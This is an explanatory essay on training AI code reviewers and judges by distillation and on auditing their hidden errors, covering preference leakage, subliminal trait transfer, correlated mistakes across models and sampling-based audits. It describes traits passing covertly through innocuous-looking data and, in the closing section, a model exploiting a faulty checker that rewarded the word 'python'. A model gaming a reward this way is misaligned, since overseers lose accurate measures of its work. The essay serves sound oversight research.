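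A student that agrees more with its teacher isn't always more accurate. In two experiments, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) trained image classifiers on more and more of their teachers' predictions. Agreement rose in both, but accuracy on test images fell in one and rose only slightly in the other. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

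High agreement on one test set may not carry over to other tasks either. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that fine-tuned judges had become classifiers for a single task, overfitted to their training data.

### Preference leakage

A reviewer may have to judge code from a model that learned from the same teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether judges favour related models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, using base models to avoid students that had already learned from other models' text. The three large models then judged the students in pairs.

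Write WR(i, j) for the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and AVG(i, j) for the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score for two models is

½ · [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%. Each student then averages 50%, each judge puts its own student 10 points above that average, and the score is 10/50 = 20%. The table gives averages over two sets of test questions.

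| Models that taught and judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A high score means the judges disagree and each tends to favor its own student, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong. Both pairs with high scores include Gemini, so the cause could be specific to that model.

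A second test checked GPT-4's judgments against human preferences, using pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4 by training, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the difference only to 15.6 points, while adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

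The effect was stronger when the judge was more closely related to the model that wrote the training text. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score was 23.6% when the judge had written the text itself and 19.3% to 22.3% when a student of the judge had written it, so the preference can persist through two generations of training. The score fell to 8.9% when the writer and judge were different models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they came from different series of the same family.

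The score also fell to 5.2% when the related model only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing the training text. A teacher that ranks a student's own outputs may therefore pass on less of its style than one whose text the student copies. Mixing in text from other sources helped in proportion to the amount added, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold for the related model's share.

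Asking a judge model won't reveal this bias, because judges barely do better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. A small trained classifier, however, identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers do have recognisable features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

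The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Chang and colleagues found no sign of a similar bias, possibly because their judges were looking for concrete failures and could consult reference instructions. GPT-5, its distilled student, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all ranked models from three companies in the same order. A code reviewer is probably more prone to this bias when it comments on clarity or design than when it reports a bug that a test can confirm.

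### Imitation of style

A student can also sound as competent as its teacher when it isn't. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the students did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to give confident, well-organised answers, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

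Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions brought a student close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Code review is also fairly narrow, and later critics and judges trained on a stronger model's text have made real gains on benchmarks. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to whether a distilled reviewer will reach correct verdicts.

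It may still be a good guide to the quality of the reviewer's explanations. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, then had an AI judge check each reasoning step for factual errors. Two clinical experts also checked 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

| | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
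|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, by majority of 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.1% | |
| Flawed steps, according to the AI judge | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Flawed steps, according to the first expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Flawed steps, according to the second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

The student's answers improved while its explanations got worse. In one example, the student chose the right answer both before and after training, but after training its explanation confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Most of these errors can't have been copied from the teacher, because the teacher's own steps had far fewer errors. The student had learned to write detailed explanations like an expert's without having all the knowledge they required.

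Filtering by the final answer doesn't solve this. On questions that the student got right both before and after training, the share of flawed steps still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In a code review, a programmer who followed a false reason for a correct verdict might fix the wrong line.

The increase was smaller in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mistral-7B began with much lower accuracy and more flawed steps, and its explanations improved. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a student is capable enough to imitate expert explanations and a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked. Code reviews fit that description when developers grade only the verdict.

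### Traits in unrelated data

Checking a teacher's text for mistakes may not catch everything the text passes on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
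2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else.
3. A student that starts from the same model trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often names cats, but the rate depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when training updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when it used the smallest version of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

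When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each size of LoRA add-on, the smallest add-ons passed on the teacher's preference most strongly. Training all the weights also transferred it once there were 500,000 sequences. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, because it peaked at medium-sized add-ons and vanished when all the weights were trained, but they used the same learning rate for every size. Developers who train a reviewer with a small add-on to save money therefore can't assume that the lighter method keeps hidden traits out.

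Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A test without that prompt could therefore miss the trait almost entirely.

The most important condition for transfer is that the teacher and student share a starting model. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. One proposed explanation is that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers, and that another model would link owls to different numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found transfer in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that process both images and text.

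Having the student write its own training text doesn't prevent the transfer. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student wrote five number sequences for each request. A judge with the same base model, told to love a particular animal, picked the best and worst sequences. Training on these pairs moved the student's preference toward the judge's animal, and swapping the labels moved it away. The effect was uneven, and weakest for pandas.

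Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward close to the one in on-policy distillation. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and its reward for each list was the judge's log probability for that list. In 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animals, the student's animal preference moved measurably toward the judge's. The changes were small, typically altering the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few percent. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers could also pass on those tendencies. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, but they could have missed a small effect.

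These experiments mostly involve simple preferences, and none tests whether a failure to notice a certain kind of bug can spread this way. A general tendency, such as approving code too readily, seems more likely to spread than a specific one, such as missing unsafe path checks.

### The same mistakes in different models

A developer could check a distilled reviewer against a model from another company, but this helps only if the other model makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

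| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing the overlap between models' wrong answers with random choice makes it look more significant than it is, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone, including people. But the overlap was larger for more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers and, where known, architecture and size. When a model judged others by its own answers, it overrated weaker models because it approved the wrong answers they shared. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong.

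Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

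Nine AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability increased, even between models from different developers, but the cause is unclear.

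Newer work suggests the pattern has continued. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. Six leading judges with a correlation of 0.44 therefore count as 6 / 3.2 ≈ 1.9 votes. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so a less accurate model can still be useful for a second opinion.

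*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that its nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on less than one item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

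Differences between a supervisor's mistakes and its student's are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to label examples for students with 7 to 9 billion. Training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Students gained more when their errors were less similar to their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. These are only correlations, and the supervisors supplied simple labels instead of critiques.

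This can be consistent with the finding that on-policy distillation works best when teacher and student already make similar predictions, because that finding concerned predictions of the next token, whereas Goel and colleagues compared answers to whole questions. A good teacher for a reviewer might write much as the reviewer does but miss different bugs. Training a specialist from the reviewer's own starting model could produce such a teacher, but it also creates the conditions for hidden trait transfer.

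### Errors removed and errors added

A stronger teacher usually removes more errors than it adds. Suppose a reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 20 of 100 programs and its teacher on 8, including 5 that the reviewer also gets wrong. If the reviewer learns to copy the teacher perfectly, it loses 15 errors and gains 3. DeepCritic improved greatly by copying a larger model's critiques, so copying can be worthwhile even when the student inherits some mistakes. *JudgeLM* even reports that its judges did better than their teacher on some benchmarks.

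A teacher's mistakes may also follow a pattern that makes them easier to correct. In *Cliff* (2026), a model judging students' solutions rarely rejected a correct one but missed an error in about 10% of cases, so developers would mainly need to recheck the solutions it approved. The judge in *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) decided whether documents were relevant to a request and agreed with people 92.6% of the time. It mostly erred by rejecting relevant documents, so developers would need to recheck the ones it rejected.

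When developers correct a fixed set of labels, every student that trains on it benefits. In the medical study, 4.3% of the teacher's explanations came from questions where it had seen the right answer before explaining it. Removing these explanations reduced the rise in flawed steps from 16.0 to 11.8 points on 500 questions. A self-trained reviewer, however, produces new training text in each round, so an audit of the old text soon becomes outdated.

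On-policy distillation has the same disadvantage even with a strong teacher, because the teacher scores new text from the student at every step. Its scores can be unreliable on text it didn't write, as in the ice-cube example, and auditing the teacher's own answers would not reveal this.

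## How can the hidden errors be found and measured?

Suppose a teacher and its student each label 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe. The teacher misjudges 100 of them and the student misjudges 150. The developers have no gold labels and see only how often the two agree, which depends on how many errors they share.

| | 80 shared errors | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 830 | 765 |
| Only the teacher wrong | 20 | 85 |
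| Only the student wrong | 70 | 135 |
| Both wrong | 80 | 15 |
| Agreement | 91% | 78% |
| Student's accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The student is equally accurate in both columns, but a developer who grades it by its agreement with the teacher would rate it 13 points higher in the first. To save gold labels, the developer might check only the cases where the two disagree. That would find 70 of the student's errors in the first column and 135 in the second, but miss the errors that the teacher shares, 80 in the first column and 15 in the second.

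### Auditing the agreed cases

Developers can measure the shared errors by drawing a random sample of agreed cases and getting gold labels for them. In the first column, 80 of the 910 agreed verdicts are wrong, or 8.8%. A sample of 200 would contain about 18 errors, with a standard error of √(0.088 × 0.912 / 200), or about 2 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 5% to 13%. In the second column, the true rate is 1.9%, and the sample would contain about four errors. A sample of 200 is therefore usually enough to distinguish the two rates.

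A real panel of judges produced almost the same hidden rate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine models judge how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the gold label. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was wrong far more often when the judges disagreed (36.9%), so disagreements are worth checking first. But checking only disagreements would miss 29 of the panel's 280 errors, because the judges were unanimous on those items.

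Other audits have been more reassuring. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) used two rounds of model review to find tasks with inconsistent materials in a cybersecurity benchmark. Experts settled the 107 cases on which the rounds disagreed. Reviewers who could not see the labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 agreed cases and overturned two. Both came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers checked 25. The estimated share of wrong labels is therefore (149/1,400) × (2/25) ≈ 0.85%. The paper does not treat this as an upper limit, because the other groups may contain errors that the sample missed. If the other 65 cases were a simple random sample of the remaining 1,251, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 4.5% in those groups.

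An audit should report how many labels people overturned. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two people checked 200 random examples on which two models had agreed. The two people's agreement with each other on where the errors were was over 95%. The paper takes this as a sign that the models' labels are reliable, but it mainly shows that the two people were consistent.

Gold labels can be wrong too. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware designs, using simulation results as labels. Six of the 120 designs labeled buggy were correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to miss. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined about 1,000 benchmark questions on which models' answers conflicted with the gold label, and an automated check found the label wrong in 23.8%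 of them. The paper does not extend this rate to the full benchmarks, because the questions were not a random sample.

Like any small random sample, an audit of 200 cases will usually miss a flaw that occurs in only one program in 1,000.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Gold labels can also correct the share of programs that a judge passes. Write q for this share and p for the share that are actually good. Sensitivity is the share of good programs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad programs that it rejects. The programs that pass are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that slipped through:

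q = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the classic way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges, with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of gold labels.

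Suppose a judge passes 80% of programs and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Then the true share of good programs is p = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The raw pass rate is slightly too low because the judge rejects more good programs (8.3% of the total) than it passes bad ones (5%). If a weaker code writer produces only 30% good programs, the same judge passes 48%, so the raw pass rate is too high.

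Developers have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the code writer's current outputs. If the writer now makes subtler mistakes, the judge's specificity may have fallen to 0.5. The same pass rate of 80% then gives p = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so a developer using the old figures would overestimate p by 8 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good outputs changes, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example where they don't. Mistral Large judged biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

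The correction made things worse because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which Fiedler calls J, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. A shared correction can still mislead when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen when the two were almost equally accurate.

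Another method, PPI++, starts with the share of good answers in a gold-labelled sample of the model's own outputs. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on all outputs and on the sample. When the judge is poor, this fraction shrinks toward zero and the estimate relies on the gold labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

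### How many gold labels a judge can save

Developers use judges to reduce the number of gold labels they need, but correcting a judge requires gold labels too. In the 80% example, suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad programs to measure sensitivity and specificity. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the standard error of p is about 4.4 points. If people instead labelled 200 random programs and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues found a similar disadvantage on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested beat using human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

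Methods such as PPI++ combine the judge's verdicts with the gold labels and so avoid doing worse than the labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any unbiased method of this kind can gain. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, then n gold labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

In the 80% example, ρ² is about 0.31, so 200 gold labels are worth at most 291.

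Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case, a judge can at most double the value of the gold labels, however many verdicts it gives.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. A judge that approves every answer makes 100 errors, but its verdicts carry no information, so ρ is zero. The most useful judge with 100 errors rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Only half of its rejections are correct, so ρ² is 0.44 and each gold label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. This limit approaches 2 as the model's error rate falls, if the judge's error rate stays equal to it.

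The example also shows why a high agreement rate isn't enough. Both judges are right 90% of the time, but one saves almost half the labels and the other saves none. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 85% agreement can be biased enough to overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 15 points.

In the experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged much weaker ones, and it was often far smaller. The limit is higher for a judge that is better than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes a quarter as many errors, the limit rises from 2 to 8. This higher limit could apply to reviewers that run code, since confirming a bug with a test may be much easier than writing correct code. The theorem assumes that developers choose cases for labelling at random. Dividing the cases into groups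 first could do slightly better, though it rarely helped much in the experiments.

### Planting errors

Developers can avoid some labelling by planting errors in correct work, because they then know where each error is. They can test every new version of an overseer on the same errors.

Planted errors tend to be too easy to catch. Mahmud compared them with real bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. Each planted bug changed a single operation, and 12 reviewers missed 9 of 504. The real bugs came mostly from code that language models had written, and the same reviewers missed 28 of 504. A single changed operation may stand out more than a model's own bug, which sits in code written to look right. The reviewers wrongly rejected correct designs about equally often in both tests (21% and 22%).

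The gap is much larger in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), where code reviewers had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs were small, familiar and unambiguous, and the real ones were none of these, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, a developer who tested only on planted bugs would have badly overestimated how well these reviewers perform on real ones.

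Detection also depends on the kind of error. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 mistakes in engineering solutions by misstating a rule or formula without changing any digit. Each of the four judges caught at most about a third of them. To rule out lucky guesses, the study also showed each judge the original step, and counted an error as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original.

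That control is important because a judge can find many errors by flagging everything. One judge in *trajectory-judge* (2026) flagged 45% of the faults that the paper classes as silent, but also 33% of runs without a fault. A small test can also miss false alarms. Another evaluator raised none in 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that upper limit, if 5% of runs in use had faults, only about 55% of its alarms would be right.

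Planted errors may still be useful for ranking overseers. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) studied tests written by different models and found that models whose tests caught more planted bugs also tended to write tests that caught more real ones. But the study covered software tests, not overseers, and people can only plant flaws they have thought of.

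### Checking with other models or programs

A judge from another model family can flag possible errors in verdicts on which the teacher and student agree. In the opening example, suppose such a judge flags 40 of the 80 shared errors and 33 of the 830 correct verdicts. Developers would then find 40 errors by checking 73 cases. The other 837 agreed cases would still contain 40 errors, but developers would need a random audit to estimate that number.

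However, strong models from different companies often share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would. Asking judges to reason first may not help, since it made their errors more alike in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to contradict this. The errors of leading Gemini, GPT and Claude judges overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But a low overlap can still be higher than chance would produce. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of cases, and both are wrong on one-fifth of the cases that at least one gets wrong. Then both are wrong on 3.3% of all cases, compared with 1% if their errors were unrelated.

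A low measured correlation between judges' votes doesn't prove that the judges are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* changed gold labels to simulate a group of judges with a shared weakness. As the changes increased, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority vote became less reliable. The paper's methods for detecting such patterns need about 100 trusted labels, so a gold audit is still necessary even with an outside judge.

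An ordinary program may be a better second checker than another model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% and a majority of model judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, slightly more than the 96% expected if their misses were unrelated. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program found all 553 planted faults in recorded research evidence, while two model judges with the same evidence found 62% and 58%. Programs do well on properties that someone has written down precisely, but the rule engine in *trajectory-judge* missed more than half of the silent faults because its rules didn't cover two of the six fault types.

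### Consistency tests

Some errors can be found without gold labels. If a judge prefers answer A when it comes first but answer B when the order is swapped, at least one verdict is wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models this way on 650 questions with six answers each. It also checked for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

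Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, so at least about one in eight of their verdicts in those cases must have been wrong. More consistent models also tended to score higher on two labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so these tests are an easy way to compare judges and reject unstable ones. People were also inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, so human preferences can be unreliable as gold labels for subjective questions.

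Consistency tests put a lower limit on a judge's error rate but no upper limit. A reviewer that approves every path check would pass all of these tests. Repeated sampling has the same weakness. Mahmud drew five verdicts per design from each of three models, and all five matched for 93% to 94% of the designs. Taking the majority verdict didn't improve accuracy, because most of the errors were systematic.

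### Repeating the audit after each round

An audit measures an overseer's errors on one set of outputs, but training changes those outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the verifiers that supply rewards in reinforcement learning. In one study, a verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers became stronger. If sensitivity stayed at 0.9, this drop would reduce J from 0.58 to 0.07 and make the pass-rate correction almost useless.

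The errors may also be rare until training makes them common, as with reward models that go stale. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. If such a trigger first appeared in one output in 10,000, an audit of 200 outputs would have a 2% chance of including it. The same audit would easily find it after training made it common. Gupta and Joshi conclude that audits before training may understate the errors a model can exploit, although no study has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

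After an update that changes only the judge, developers can test the new version on programs they have already labelled, as long as it wasn't trained on those labels. If the code writer has changed, they need gold labels for its new programs. By comparing two audits of 200 agreed cases each, with error rates near 8.8%, developers can reliably detect only a change of about 6 percentage points or more. Pooling several rounds would reduce the standard error but also average out the change the audits are meant to detect.
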